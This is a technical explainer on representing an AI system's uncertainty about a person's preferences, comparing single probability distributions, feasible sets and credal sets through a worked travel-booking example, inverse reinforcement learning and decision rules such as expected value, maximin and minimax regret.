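# Set-based versus probabilistic representations of uncertainty about human preferences

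## The problem and three ways to represent it

A system that chooses on a person's behalf, such as a recommender, a booking agent or a household robot, has to estimate what that person wants. It has limited evidence, such as a few past choices or a handful of answers, so it remains uncertain. In the probabilistic tradition, the system represents this uncertainty by assigning probabilities to the preferences the person might have. In the set-based tradition, it keeps every preference that the evidence has not ruled out, without assigning probabilities to them. A later idea, the credal set, combines the two by using a set of probability distributions. Statisticians, economists and AI researchers have all worked on these representations, often under different names. Two booking agents with the same answers from a person may book different trips if they represent their uncertainty differently.

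### Why systems infer preferences

A system has to infer what people want when they can't write it down in full. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) observe that people rarely can, and that an objective specified by hand tends to produce unwanted behaviour in some situations. They treat even a written objective as evidence of what its author intended, alongside comparisons, demonstrations, physically correcting a robot and switching it off.

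Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) point out in *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets* that people also find it hard to put numbers on their preferences. Each further question takes time and mental effort to answer, so the system usually has to act with incomplete information.

A system that doesn't infer a user's preferences falls back on a default. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, language models without specific training often assume that everyone wants the cheapest option. Guessing works even less well when preferences change during the conversation. In *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark in which language-model agents shop and book travel for simulated users, some preferences are unstated, some are negotiable, some are impossible to meet, and some form only once the agent mentions a relevant fact. The strongest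 of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now an old model, satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time.

### Reward functions and the travel example

A reward function, which economists call a utility function, gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. The idea that choices reveal such a function comes from economics. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea's appeal to representation theorems, which show that a utility function can represent any preference ordering that obeys certain axioms of rationality. The best known of these theorems is by von Neumann and Morgenstern.

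Researchers dispute whether real people fit the description. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that some values do not trade off on a single scale, and that people construct preferences from reasons rather than retrieving ones they already have. Viappiani and Boutilier accept much of this and call the utility-based view a methodological convenience. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) similarly claims that people either have a hidden reward function or can reasonably be modeled as if they did. The methods that follow need at least the weaker claim, because without it there is nothing definite to be uncertain about.

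Flight booking has become a common test case. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) introduced a game in which each flight has eight features, such as carrier and price, and the user's reward is a weighted sum of them. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Sha and colleagues cut the features to four (departure time, duration, number of stops and cost). Their simulated user picks one of three flights in each of five rounds, and the assistant must infer the weights from the picks alone.

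A smaller case of the same kind is enough to separate the three representations. A travel assistant knows that its user gives comfort a weight w, somewhere between 0 and 1, and gives cheapness the remaining weight 1 − w. It does not know w. Four trips are available:

- Option A, the comfortable trip, is worth 10w.
- Option B, the cheap trip, is worth 10(1 − w).
- Option C, a compromise, is worth 5 + w.
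- Option D, a night journey, is worth 4 + 6w + 10v, where v is the user's taste for night travel and lies between −1 (hates it) and 1 (loves it). The assistant does not know v either.

For a user with w = 0.8, A is worth 8, B is worth 2, C is worth 5.8, and D, the night journey, could be worth anything from −1.2 to 18.8. Among A, B and C, B is best for users with w below about 0.45, A is best for those above about 0.56, and C is best for those in between. The assistant asks one question, "A or B?", and the user says A.

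The hypothesis space is the collection of all reward functions and response models (assumptions about how people answer) that the learner can consider. In the travel example, the reward part of this space is a rectangle with one point for each pair of w and v. No point in the rectangle represents a user who cares about carbon emissions, and more answers from that user won't add one. In the experiment by Qiu and colleagues, the reward part was a list of 624 reward functions, short enough for a computer to check one by one.

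### From reward functions to answers

The answer "A" is evidence about w only given an assumption about how the user's reward function produces answers, including how often the user errs. This assumption is called the response model. Three response models are in common use.

Under the error-free model, the person always picks the option with the highest reward. The answer "A" then means that 10w is at least 10(1 − w), so w is at least 0.5. Choosing from k options gives k − 1 such inequalities. The simulated users in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) follow this model, except in test sets where random choices replace some of theirs.

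With a fixed error rate, the person picks a wrong option with the same small probability however much is at stake. In Viappiani and Boutilier's version, the person chooses each inferior option on a menu of k with probability δ, and the best option with probability 1 − (k − 1)δ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a hybrid from 2017 in which people answer at random 10% of the time and otherwise follow the logistic model.

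The logistic model makes errors more likely when the options are close. If r(x) and r(y) are the rewards of two options, the probability that the person chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(x) − r(y))))

The rationality coefficient β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0, both answers are equally likely, and as β grows, the model approaches error-free choice. Viappiani and Boutilier calculate that the person errs a little over 26% of the time when the gap in reward is 1/β, and less than 1% of the time when it is 5/β.

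For pairs of options, this is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the original form, in which each item has a positive strength p and item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r turns this into the logistic formula with β = 1. Developers of language models commonly use the Bradley-Terry model to train reward models, the networks that score outputs by predicted human preference. One justification for the formula is that the person perceives each reward with a random disturbance added and picks whichever looks larger. If the disturbances follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the logistic formula.

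The three models differ most for users who are nearly indifferent. The table gives the probability that a user answers "A" to the assistant's question for four values of w.

| Response model | w = 0.2 | w = 0.45 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed error rate of 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Logistic, β = 1 | 0.002 | 0.27 | 0.88 | above 0.999 |

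A user with w = 0.45 slightly prefers the cheap trip, but under the logistic model still answers "A" more than a quarter of the time. Under the error-free model, that answer permanently rules out w = 0.45.

The logistic formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to every reward does not change the choice probabilities, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Doubling every reward while halving β does not change them either, so a learner cannot estimate β without calibration questions for which it already knows the rewards.

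A deeper ambiguity is whether users choose what they want or the opposite. The answer "A" fits a user who wants comfort, but it fits equally well a user who wants a low price and reliably picks the opposite. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a bias towards simpler explanations does not separate all such cases. The hypothesis space should therefore include the response model as well as the reward function. A learner that fixes the response model in advance makes a substantive assumption about the person.

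### Three representations, and the rule each one needs

With the user's answer in hand, the assistant can hold what it now believes in any of these forms:

- One probability distribution gives every hypothesis in the space a weight, and Bayes' rule revises the weights after each answer.
- A feasible set contains the reward functions that the answers have not ruled out, with no weights on them; when a lower and an upper limit on each reward or weight describe the set, those limits are interval bounds.
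- A credal set is a set of probability distributions, usually closed and convex, that together represent one state of belief, so that an option has a lower and an upper expected value where a single distribution would give one number.

"Convex" here means that the set contains every mixture of its members. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) credits the philosopher Isaac Levi with the term "credal set" and Peter Walley with the general theory around it.

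The first two forms are closely related. Jeon and colleagues give both an inequality on rewards and a logistic probability for about a dozen kinds of feedback. The probability reduces to the inequality as β goes to infinity. In the travel example, the error-free model leaves a feasible set with w between 0.5 and 1 and v between −1 and 1.

None of the three forms, not even a single probability distribution, determines which trip to book. Viappiani and Boutilier separate the system's belief state from the criterion it then needs to score the options given that state. Suppose the assistant gives equal weight to every w from 0.5 to 1 and has to choose between A and C. On average A is worth 7.5 and C is worth 5.75, so an assistant that maximises expected reward books A. With the same belief, a more cautious assistant might average only over the worst tenth of cases for each option. A then scores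 5.25 and C about 5.53, so it books C.

The same is true of sets. Over the same range of w, maximin (choose the option whose worst case is best) selects C, because C never falls below 5.5 and A can fall to 5. Minimax regret, which minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the best option, selects A. For credal sets, *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) gets from a set of distributions to a single decision by applying a worst-case rule to the bad tail of the losses.

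Caution can thus come from the decision rule as well as from the representation. This complicates many comparisons, because the literature tends to pair each representation with a particular rule. Viappiani and Boutilier, for example, analyse one framework that combines a probability distribution with expected utility and another that combines a feasible set with minimax regret, so a difference in their recommendations could come from either the representation or the rule. Observing a system's behaviour is also not enough to identify its beliefs, because different beliefs can lead to the same choice, as Tsvilodub and colleagues stress.

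### Three tests

The travel example is easy if the user fits the assistant's assumptions, answers correctly and wants a trip much like A or B, but real users break each of these conditions.

The first test is what each representation settles on when the truth is not among its candidates, a problem called misspecification, and whether the assistant gets any sign that something is wrong. The user may have said "A" because the cheap trip changes planes at an airport they dread, not because of a trade-off between comfort and cost. No value of w describes this user. The response model can be wrong too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list framing effects, loss aversion and anchoring among the ways people systematically depart from their best option, whereas the standard models allow only for random noise. Some people even choose A over B, B over C and C over A, which no assignment of scores can reproduce.

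The second test is how far a few false answers can mislead the assistant, and whether later true answers can correct it. Some false answers are mistakes by a user who is tired, misreads the question or taps the wrong button. Even people paid to answer carefully often disagree. The 2023 survey cites a project in which screened labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Other false answers are deliberate. A travel agent with access to the user's account might answer "A" to steer the bookings towards expensive trips, and would choose whichever lie does the most damage.

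The third test concerns situations that the answers never covered, such as option D. Neither A nor B involves a night journey, so the assistant learns about w but not v from the user's answer, unless it began with a belief that links the two tastes. Without such a belief, more questions about daytime trips wouldn't help it learn v either. Jeon and colleagues show the same thing with a robot that crosses a room with a rug. A person compares two paths that both end at the goal, so the comparison doesn't show how much the person cares about reaching it. Sometimes the user could not have answered the missing question. One shopper in *AcCoRD* has never heard of running shoes with carbon-fibre plates, and wants them as soon as the agent mentions a pair. Before booking D, the assistant has to assign some value to a taste it has never asked about, or find a reason to hold back.

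## One probability distribution over reward functions

A learner that holds a single distribution uses Bayes' rule to revise the weight it gives each reward function. For a reward function R and data D,

P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D)

The prior P(R) is the weight R had before the data arrived. The likelihood P(D | R) is the probability the response model assigns to those data if R is the person's true reward function. Dividing by P(D), the average likelihood over the whole space, makes the new weights sum to one. They do so even when every hypothesis in the space is false, so the posterior alone does not show whether the space is misspecified.

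Suppose the travel assistant's prior on w is uniform and its user errs 10% of the time. The answer "A" has probability 0.9 for every w above 0.5 and 0.1 for every w below. After hearing "A", the assistant puts probability 0.9 on the upper half of the range and 0.1 on the lower half, still uniform within each half. The mean of w is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. On average A is therefore worth 7, B is worth 3 and C is worth 5.7, so of these three the assistant books A.

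A different response model would hardly change the averages here, since the mean of w would be 0.75 under the error-free model and about 0.74 under the logistic model with β = 1. The choice of model would matter more for later answers, because only the error-free model permanently rules out users who prefer the cheap trip.

### Learning from observed behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from what someone does over time. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir infer a probability distribution over reward functions. Their setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The reward function gives each state a number, and later rewards count for less. The learner knows everything except the reward function and watches an expert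 act. In the paper's opening example, the same behaviour fits at least three reward functions, each with its high reward in a different state, which is why they use a distribution.

The prior can encode what the learner knows about the type of task. Without such knowledge, Ramachandran and Amir use a uniform prior between a minimum and a maximum reward. If most states probably matter very little, a Gaussian or Laplace prior concentrates probability near zero. For adventure games, they use a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states, because whether a door is locked stops mattering once the player has the treasure.

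The likelihood extends the logistic model from single choices to long-run plans. Let Q(s, a) be the total discounted reward that the expert can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The probability that the expert takes action a is

P(a | s, R) = e^(αQ(s, a)) / Σ_b e^(αQ(s, b))

where b runs over all the available actions and α does the job that β did before. The likelihood of the whole record is the product of these terms. Multiplying them assumes that the expert follows one fixed policy throughout, and the model also assumes that the expert is pursuing reward rather than exploring.

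The posterior has one dimension for every state, so nobody can compute it by listing all the reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it instead, with an algorithm called PolicyWalk:

1. Start at a random reward function on a fine grid.
2. Pick one of its neighbours on the grid at random.
3. Divide the neighbour's posterior probability by the current one's. The awkward term P(D) cancels.
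4. Move to the neighbour if the ratio is at least 1. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio, or stay put.
5. Repeat many times and average the reward functions visited.

In the long run, the walk visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. Finding Q takes the most computation, because it requires solving a planning problem for every candidate. PolicyWalk reduces this work by keeping the current best plan and updating it only when a move makes it suboptimal. "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that, for a uniform prior and suitably small rewards, the number of steps needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states.

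They tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of simulated expert, both competent but imperfect. It recovered rewards more accurately and produced better plans than an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell that returns one reward function. That algorithm is a special case, because it returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior if the expert is optimal and the learner sees the full policy. When the posterior has several peaks, the most probable reward function can be a poor summary of the distribution.

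For years this approach worked only on small problems. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extended sampling to continuous spaces by drawing the Q values first, since computing rewards from Q values is much easier than the reverse. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) replaced sampling with a fitted Gaussian approximation, and their method learned to play Pong and Space Invaders from raw pixels and 20 demonstrations. On 100 small grid worlds, its 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 52% for an older fast method. The simulated experts in these grid worlds followed the logistic model that the learner assumed, so the test shows that the method approximates the posterior well, but not how well the posterior would fit real people.

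### Why only the mean reward matters

A learner with a full posterior might be expected to act differently from one with a single best guess. If it maximises expected reward and has no chance to learn more, it does not. Let n(s) be the expected number of visits that a plan makes to state s, with later visits discounted. These numbers depend on the plan and on how the world works, and not on what the person wants. The value of the plan under reward function R is

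V(R) = Σ_s n(s) R(s)

This is linear in R, so averaging over the posterior gives

E[V(R)] = Σ_s n(s) E[R(s)]

The right-hand side is the plan's value under the mean reward function. The best plan for an uncertain learner is therefore the best plan for a person known to have the mean rewards. Ramachandran and Amir show that minimising the expected shortfall from the person's own best plan selects the same plan, because the value of the person's best plan does not depend on what the learner does.

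In the travel example, an assistant certain that w = 0.7 makes the same booking as one whose belief about w only has a mean of 0.7. The same is true of v, which affects the value of option D, the night journey. If the assistant's belief about v is uniform between −1 and 1, the mean of v is 0 and D is worth 4 + 6 × 0.7 = 8.2, more than A. The assistant therefore books the night journey without knowing anything about how the user feels about night travel, just as it would for a user it knew to be indifferent.

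The spread of the posterior can still affect the outcome if the assistant can ask a question, if the user can correct it, or if it follows a different decision rule. One such rule is the risk-averse rule that averages over the worst tenth of cases. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard, 2020) uses another. This rule compares each option with every rival and averages the option's shortfall over the posterior, counting cases where the option wins as zero. It then recommends the option whose largest average shortfall against any rival is smallest. Among A, B and C, option A scores 0.5 and C scores 1.6, so here the rule also selects A.

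The average depends on how each person's rewards are scaled. Doubling all of a person's rewards changes none of their preferences, even between gambles, but it doubles their influence on the mean. For example, if two users with w = 0.9 and w = 0.2 are equally likely, A averages 5.5 and B averages 4.5. Doubling the second user's rewards raises the averages to 6.5 for A and 8.5 for B, so the recommendation flips although neither user wants anything different. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, acknowledges that the average makes sense only if the utility functions share a calibrated scale, and suggests that readers worried about this think of utility as money. A follow-up by Boutilier (2003) examines when decisions based on such averages are sensible. Researchers usually fix the scale by convention, for instance by giving everyone's best outcome a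 1 and everyone's worst a 0.

### Choosing which question to ask

A distribution over reward functions lets the assistant put a price on a question before asking it. The expected value of information of a question q is

EVOI(q) = Σ_r P(r) max_x E[u(x) | r] − max_x E[u(x)]

where r runs over the possible answers, x over the options, and u(x) is the reward of x. The first term is the expected reward of the best option after hearing the answer, averaged over the answers the user might give. The second is the expected reward of the best option now.

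Before the assistant asked "A or B?", the mean of w was 0.5, and the best of A, B and C was C, worth 5.5. Either answer raises the best option to 7, so the question was worth 1.5. Asking it again, with a fresh chance of error, is worth much less. If the first answer was "A", the user repeats it with probability 0.82, which raises A to about 7.44. Otherwise the two answers cancel, and C is again the best option at 5.5. The average is 7.09, so the second question is worth 0.09, and an assistant that subtracts 0.1 per question for the user's time should stop after the first.

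With a single distribution, EVOI is never negative, because the assistant can always ignore the answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal version of this argument. Some decision rules for sets of distributions lack this guarantee.

The method's first success was in medicine. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied it to prenatal testing, where the tests carry a risk of miscarriage and the right choice depends on how a woman regards that risk and the risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. The common practice was to recommend testing to every woman over 35. Chajewska, Koller and Parr built a prior from the utility functions of 51 pregnant women. Their program finds the best strategy for the current distribution and stops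 if the expected loss from recommending it is small enough. Otherwise, it asks the question with the highest EVOI and repeats the process. Each question offers a choice between some outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes.

Although the model had 108 outcomes, the program needed only 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age. The average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the worst case reached 0.28. A stricter stopping rule raised the average to between 5.9 and 9 questions and cut the worst loss below 0.09. The program treated every answer as correct, so these figures do not cover women who misjudge a gamble. Boutilier's 2002 model allowed for mistakes by including fixed rates of wrong "yes" and "no" answers.

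Boutilier also identified a weakness in evaluating questions one at a time. If no single answer can change the decision, every question looks worthless, even when several together could change it. This happens to the travel assistant after two answers of "A". One "B" would bring the mean of w back to 0.7, where A is still the best of the three, so the next question has an EVOI of zero. Two "B" answers in a row would switch the booking to C, so a pair of questions has a small positive value, about 0.01. Boutilier's remedy is to plan the whole interview as a sequence of decisions, which takes much more computation.

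Even the one-step version takes a lot of computation when there are many options. For example, a catalogue of a million items contains about 500 billion pairs to ask about. In *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019) avoid this by searching over imaginary items whose attributes vary continuously, then replacing the best of these with the nearest real items.

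An alternative that takes less computation is to pick the question expected to reduce uncertainty the most. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) selects comparisons this way, as does *BED-LLM* (2025), which recommended better films to 200 simulated users than a language model that was only prompted to ask questions. But Vendrov and colleagues point out that little of the information about a person may bear on the decision. With a 10% error rate, "A or B?" and "Do you like night travel?" each provide about 0.53 bits of information at the outset. If no night journey is on sale, the first question is worth 1.5 and the second nothing.

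Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two criteria in language-model assistants. Their system, REVOIR, keeps a few guesses in ordinary language about what the user wants, weights them with a language model, and asks a question only when the answer should be worth more than the trouble of asking. On ambiguous factual questions, a version that maximised information gain and another that asked until its uncertainty fell far enough were nearly as accurate as REVOIR, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. On household tasks with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions. REVOIR also asked only about a fifth as many questions as that model. When users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied on the corrections. Language models played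 the users in all these tests.

### The case for a single distribution

All of these methods assume that a belief should be represented by one probability distribution. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues for maximising expected utility on the grounds that a decision rule should consider all of an act's possible outcomes and weigh each by its probability. This argument assumes that the agent already has probabilities. Savage, de Finetti and Wald tried to show why a rational agent should have them, or at least choose as if it did.

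In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities and utilities together from preferences between acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. He assumed that an agent can rank any two acts and that its rankings contain no cycles. His sure-thing principle requires the ranking of two acts to depend only on the states where their outcomes differ. The agent must also value a given outcome equally in every state. Together with a few technical axioms, these assumptions imply that the agent maximises expected utility relative to a unique probability distribution. *Bayesian Decision Theory and Stochastic Independence* (Mongin, 2019) recounts this result.

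Defenders of sets of distributions mostly reject the first axiom, since an agent with too little evidence may have no ranking. The assumption that an outcome has equal value in every state is hard to meet in preference learning, because the unknown state includes the user's own reward function, and a comfortable trip is not worth the same to every possible user. For the theorem to apply, the outcomes have to be amounts of satisfaction on a scale shared by all possible users, which raises the calibration problem again. The philosophers Meacham and Weisberg argue that theorems of this kind cannot justify either having probabilistic beliefs or maximising expected utility. One reason for doubt is that an agent's choices may fit a distribution that the agent does not believe.

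Sure-loss arguments, which go back to Bruno de Finetti, start from betting. Suppose the assistant will pay 0.6 for a ticket worth 1 if w is above 0.5, and also 0.6 for a ticket worth 1 if it is not. The two tickets together cost 1.2 and return 1, so the assistant loses 0.2 whatever w is. Prices that obey the laws of probability avoid every such loss. A related argument supports Bayes' rule. If an agent announces in advance that it will revise its prices in some other way, a bettor can profit from it whatever the evidence is.

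Both arguments assume that the agent names one price at which it will either buy or sell, and accepts any combination of bets at its prices. An agent that buys either ticket only at 0.4 or less and sells only at 0.6 or more has no single probability that w is above 0.5, yet nobody can use these tickets to guarantee that it loses money.

The statistician Abraham Wald reached a similar conclusion in the 1940s without relying on bets or on axioms about preference. His complete class theorem concerns decision rules, which specify a choice for each possible set of data and are compared by their expected loss under each hypothesis. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under some. With finitely many hypotheses and mild further conditions, every admissible rule maximises expected reward for some prior. Suppose the assistant could book A, B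 or a coach worth 4.8 to everyone. Neither A nor B is better than the coach for every user, but tossing a coin between them has an expected value of 5 for every user, so no prior would lead an expected-reward maximiser to book the coach.

Wald's result requires a hypothesis space that contains the truth, a correct response model, a known scale for losses and permission to randomise. Even then, it does not determine which prior to use, and a prior that is badly wrong about the user can still yield an admissible rule. The result also gives no reason to fault the earlier, cautious maximin choice of C, because an assistant that maximises expected reward would book C too if its mean for w lay between 0.5 and about 0.56.

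## Sets and intervals of reward functions

A learner that keeps only a feasible set needs no prior, but it can't treat one remaining reward function as more plausible than another. It still has to assume a starting range. The travel assistant, for example, assumes that w lies between 0 and 1 before it asks anything.

### How an answer cuts the set

Market researchers developed much of the geometry for conjoint analysis, a family of survey methods in which people choose among product profiles and the researcher infers how much they value each feature. Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004), in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, treat each respondent as a point u whose coordinates are these feature values. If a respondent who makes no errors picks profile x over profile y, then

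u · (x − y) ≥ 0

The inequality places u on one side of a hyperplane, a flat boundary that is a line in two dimensions. Each answer rules out the points on the other side of its boundary. After several answers, the remaining points form a polyhedron, a convex region with flat sides.

The method picks each new question so that any answer removes about half of the polyhedron. With two profiles per question, it works as follows:

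1. Find the analytic centre of the polyhedron, the point with the largest geometric mean distance to the sides.
2. Approximate the polyhedron by an ellipsoid around this centre and find the ellipsoid's longest axis, the direction in which the feature values are least certain.
3. Take the two points where this axis meets the boundary. For each point, find the profile that a respondent with those feature values would choose on a fixed budget.
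4. Ask the respondent to choose between the two profiles.

The prices in step 3 make both profiles about equally attractive to someone at the centre, so the cut passes through the middle and across the long axis.

In simulations with 16 questions per respondent, polyhedral questions did at least as well as random, fixed and pretested designs whenever answers were accurate, though the advantage was sometimes small. When respondents also resembled one another, a Bayesian model that pooled all respondents correctly predicted a respondent's favourite in new choice sets 76% of the time with polyhedral questions and 75% with random ones. The analytic centre, which uses only one respondent's polyhedron, was correct 70% of the time. A set can therefore be good for choosing questions even when a distribution gives the better estimate.

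Toubia, Hauser and Simester also used the method to help a business school redesign its executive programmes, asking 354 respondents 12 questions each. The analytic centre reproduced every answer, and the Bayesian model reproduced 94%. The perfect score is not evidence of accuracy. Each question divides the current polyhedron, and either answer keeps one part of it, so the set never becomes empty and its centre fits every answer, even careless ones.

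In the travel example, the answer "A" left w between 0.5 and 1. A balanced next question would be a choice between A and an imaginary trip worth 7.5 to everyone, which would halve the range by splitting it at 0.75. Ten such questions would narrow the range to a width of less than 0.0005.

Interval bounds are easier to store than a polyhedron, but they can lose information. In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2007), a bound query asks whether the user prefers an outcome to a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If the best is worth 1 and the worst 0, a "yes" means the outcome is worth at least p. A comparison between two outcomes instead relates their values to each other. Suppose the travel user says they would choose D, the night journey, over A. Then 4 + 6w + 10v is at least 10w, so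 v is at least 0.4w − 0.4. Separate bounds on w and v can record only that w is between 0.5 and 1 and v is between −0.2 and 1. These bounds allow w = 1 and v = −0.2, but a user with those values would have chosen A, which is worth 10 to them, over D, which is worth 8.

### Cutting as a special case of Bayes' rule

Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, show that error-free cutting is Bayes' rule with a particular likelihood. Let Ω be the set of points consistent with all the answers D. The method implicitly assumes that

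P(D | u) = 1 if u is in Ω, and 0 otherwise

Multiplying a uniform prior by this likelihood keeps the probability density constant inside Ω and sets it to zero elsewhere. The posterior is therefore uniform on Ω, which is why the travel assistant's mean for w was 0.75 under the error-free model.

The feasible set keeps only the support of this posterior, the region where the probability density is above zero. Every prior with positive density over the whole range leads to the same set, but the posterior means can differ. If one assistant starts with a prior density proportional to w and another with one proportional to 1 − w, their means after the answer "A" are about 0.78 and 0.67. A third assistant, whose prior has positive density over the whole range but is concentrated just above 0.5, would have a mean low enough to book C.

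The correspondence depends on error-free answers. Under the other two response models, every w gives both answers a positive probability, so a learner that kept only the support would still have the full range from 0 to 1 after a thousand questions. If the learner instead cuts the range as though answers were error-free, a single mistake can permanently remove the user's true w. Later versions of the method, such as the one in *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Sauré and Vielma, 2019), use probabilities again for this reason.

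### Feasible sets from observed behaviour

Observed behaviour also yields inequalities, because an expert's plan must be at least as good as every alternative. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) traces the feasible set in inverse reinforcement learning to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell, where the idea is implicit. Most algorithms then picked one reward function from the set by an extra criterion, such as the largest margin between the expert's plan and the alternatives. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the entire set and leave the choice of a reward function for later.

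In their definition, a reward function with values between −1 and 1 is feasible if no action in any state would bring a higher total reward than following the expert. Leaving out the time index, every such function has the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − L(s, a)

Here V(s) is the value of being in state s, and s′ is the state that follows when the agent takes action a. L(s, a) is the loss from taking a, which is zero for actions the expert takes and zero or more for the rest. Any choice of V and L gives a feasible reward function if the resulting rewards stay within range. Setting both to zero everywhere gives a reward function that is also zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour optimal, so more observations of the expert never rule it out.

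The learner usually has to estimate how the world responds to actions, so it gets only an approximation of the set. Metelli and colleagues call two sets close if every member of each has a close neighbour in the other. They prove that, to come within ε of the true set with probability 1 − δ, a learner that can sample any state needs a number of observations of order

(H³SA / ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

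where H is the number of time steps, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about four times as much data, and doubling the number of time steps takes about eight times as much.

They also prove that small errors about how the world works produce small errors in the set, as long as rewards can depend freely on state, action and time. This fails if rewards can depend only on state and time. In their counterexample, the expert's action leads to the first of two possible states with a probability just above one half. A learner that estimates this probability as just below one half gets a set at a distance of at least 1 from the true one, however small its error. Errors about the expert's actions can also change the set a lot. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) calls the feasible set "unstable" because changing the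 expert's action in a single state can shrink it from a continuum to one reward function, or expand it from one to a continuum.

Each demonstration rules out fewer reward functions if the demonstrator is allowed to be less than perfect. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives each demonstrator k a declared slack ε_k. It keeps the reward functions under which that demonstrator falls short of the best possible plan by at most ε_k, then intersects the sets for all demonstrators. In the travel example, a slack of 1 would relax the condition implied by the answer "A" from w ≥ 0.5 to w ≥ 0.45.

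Adding a demonstrator cannot enlarge the intersection. Kim and colleagues prove that a varied group of imperfect demonstrators can identify the rewards under which an ideal expert would be optimal, even if no demonstrator is close to ideal. They also construct data on which two likelihood-based methods keep a fixed error while the set's error becomes as small as desired. These guarantees assume that no declared slack is too small, because that could exclude the true reward function. The method avoids a probabilistic response model, but it still requires knowing how bad each demonstrator might be.

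### Maximin and minimax regret

A set has no average, so the assistant needs a different rule for choosing. Let R be the feasible set and r(x) the reward of option x under reward function r. The two standard rules are

Maximin: choose the x with the largest min_{r in R} r(x)

Minimax regret: choose the x with the smallest max_{r in R} max_y [r(y) − r(x)]

In the second formula, y ranges over all available options, so the bracketed term is the amount by which x falls short of y. The table gives the values behind the earlier result that, after the answer "A", maximin picks C and minimax regret picks A.

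| Option | Worst-case reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 (at w = 0.5) | 0.5 (against C, at w = 0.5) |
| B | 0 (at w = 1) | 10 (against A, at w = 1) |
| C | 5.5 (at w = 0.5) | 4 (against A, at w = 1) |

Maximin counts only the 0.5 points that a user with w = 0.5 gains from C, while minimax regret compares that gain with the 4 points that a user with w = 1 loses.

Maximin also requires comparing reward levels across possible users. Suppose only w = 0.5 and w = 1 remain, and the assistant adds 6 to every reward of the first user. That user's preferences stay the same, but A's worst case becomes 10 and C's becomes 6, so maximin now picks A. Regret doesn't change, because it uses only differences within one reward function. Multiplication affects both rules. If the assistant multiplies the first user's original rewards by 10, A's largest regret rises to 5 and minimax regret switches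 to C. Braziunas and Boutilier fix the scale with the usual 0-to-1 convention.

Another way to put reward functions on a common scale is to convert their values to money. In *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2013), a person who is unsure how risk-averse to be evaluates a gamble using a set of utility functions. For each function, the person finds the sure sum of money that would be as good as the gamble, then values the gamble at the smallest of these sums. This is maximin applied to sums of money, and it accounts for people's attraction to safe options.

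With the feasible sets of Metelli and colleagues, maximin ranks all plans equally, because a reward of −1 for everything is always feasible and gives every plan the lowest possible total. Minimax regret avoids this problem because every plan has zero regret under that constant reward. In the environment where the expert acted, copying the expert minimizes the maximum regret, because the expert's regret is zero under every feasible reward function.

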